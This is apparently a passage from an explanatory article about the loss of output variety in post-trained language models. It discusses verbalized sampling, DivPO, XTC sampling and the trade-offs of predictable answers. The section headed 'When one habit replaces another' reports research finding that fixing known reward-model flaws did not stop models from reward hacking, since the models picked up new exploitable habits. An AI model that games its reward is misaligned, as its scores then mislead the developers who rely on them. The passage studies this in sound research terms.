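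The paper also reports a 25.7 per cent increase in human evaluation scores. This seems to be the rise in diversity scores for poems, from 1.90 to 2.39, rather than a gain in quality. The basic method lowered quality somewhat, as scored by an AI judge, though less in larger models. Versions that added step-by-step reasoning or several turns of conversation improved quality in the larger models.

When a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote poems after DPO, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8 per cent when the model was asked directly. Verbalized sampling therefore restored a little over half of the lost diversity. This doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss, because asking for several answers could increase diversity whatever the cause.

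*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent test, found less benefit from the probabilities. It measured how much of the range of valid answers models covered on simple questions with many possible answers. The table shows coverage after 100 answers, with results for the original verbalized-sampling prompt in the last column. A system prompt contains standing instructions for the model.

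| Model | All answers, user prompt | With probabilities, user prompt | All answers, system prompt | With probabilities, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 92.4% | 93.8% | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 87.2% | 76.3% | 77.6% |

For both models, a user prompt that simply asked for all the answers covered more of them than the original verbalized-sampling prompt did. For GPT-4o, the location of the instruction mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities. The questions had fairly clear sets of answers, so the result is weaker evidence about poems and stories.

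*PopGen* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did increase diversity in a different task, inventing behaviors for AI agents. Using a stronger model over several turns of conversation improved quality but slightly reduced diversity, because later answers stuck to themes from earlier ones. Generating extra candidates and merging them improved both quality and diversity. In one version, though, a larger pool of candidates reduced diversity. The paper suggests that the AI merging step removed unusual behaviors in favor of safe ones, undoing some of the variety that the prompt had created.

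Springer and colleagues also found that asking for multiple stories in one conversation increased variety, but the stories were still less varied than those from base models. With this method, a user who needs only one story has to generate several and choose between them.

People who control how a model samples its words can also exclude some of the most probable next tokens, a method that *XTC* (2026) tests. Two AI judges found that it made a Gemma model's creative writing less repetitive, with no measurable change in overall quality. The test used only 24 pairs of samples, so it could easily have missed a small loss of quality.

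### When one habit replaces another

Baldo and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model would remove the need for penalties. They created about 15,000 new pairs and added them to about 30,000 original examples. In each new pair, a high-scoring reply without the known flaws was preferred to a reply with at least one of them. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one. When they trained a language model with it, benchmark scores again rose and then fell, and the search produced mostly different penalties.

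This is good evidence that fixing known flaws doesn't prevent reward hacking, but weaker evidence that the old flaws turned into new ones. The search uses a small sample and adds at most one penalty at a time, so it could produce different lists even for the same model. Counting the original flaws in the new model's replies would show more clearly whether they had disappeared.

When one overused phrase seems to replace another, the formula for the ideal trained model suggests two explanations. If the phrases raise the score independently, removing the reward for one doesn't make the other more common. The second was already overused, and the developer may notice it only after getting rid of the first. But if the phrases serve the same purpose, suppressing one can make the other more common. For example, if raters like contrasts, a model that loses reward for "rather than" could use "not X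 but Y" instead.

OpenAI's models came to use "delve" less and "underscore" more, which could be an example of either. Removing the reward behind a habit, as OpenAI did with goblins, should work better than banning words one at a time, but developers first have to find that reward.

A habit can also persist in a form the usual measures miss, like the uniform emotional arcs that *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found. Rewarding variety in plot as well as wording might help, but the model could then settle into another pattern that nobody is measuring.

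### When predictable answers are better

Losing variety does no harm when users want the same answer every time, as when they ask for the capital of France. It also does no harm when the lost answers were wrong, as most were on one set of programming problems that Karouzos and colleagues used.

Sometimes users want a predictable format with varied content. In the experiment with invented people, Lanchantin and colleagues needed outputs that a program could read but that varied in names and jobs. DivPO kept the format correct in 99.8 per cent of outputs while making their content more varied. A developer can therefore reward variety in some parts of an answer and consistency in others.

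Even in creative tasks, someone who asks for one story doesn't benefit when other users get different ones. If extra variety lowers average quality, that person may get a slightly worse story, while people who ask repeatedly or read many AI-written stories benefit. Users can choose this trade for themselves through prompting. Prompting does less to reduce overused phrases, because a reader who is tired of them can't change other people's prompts.
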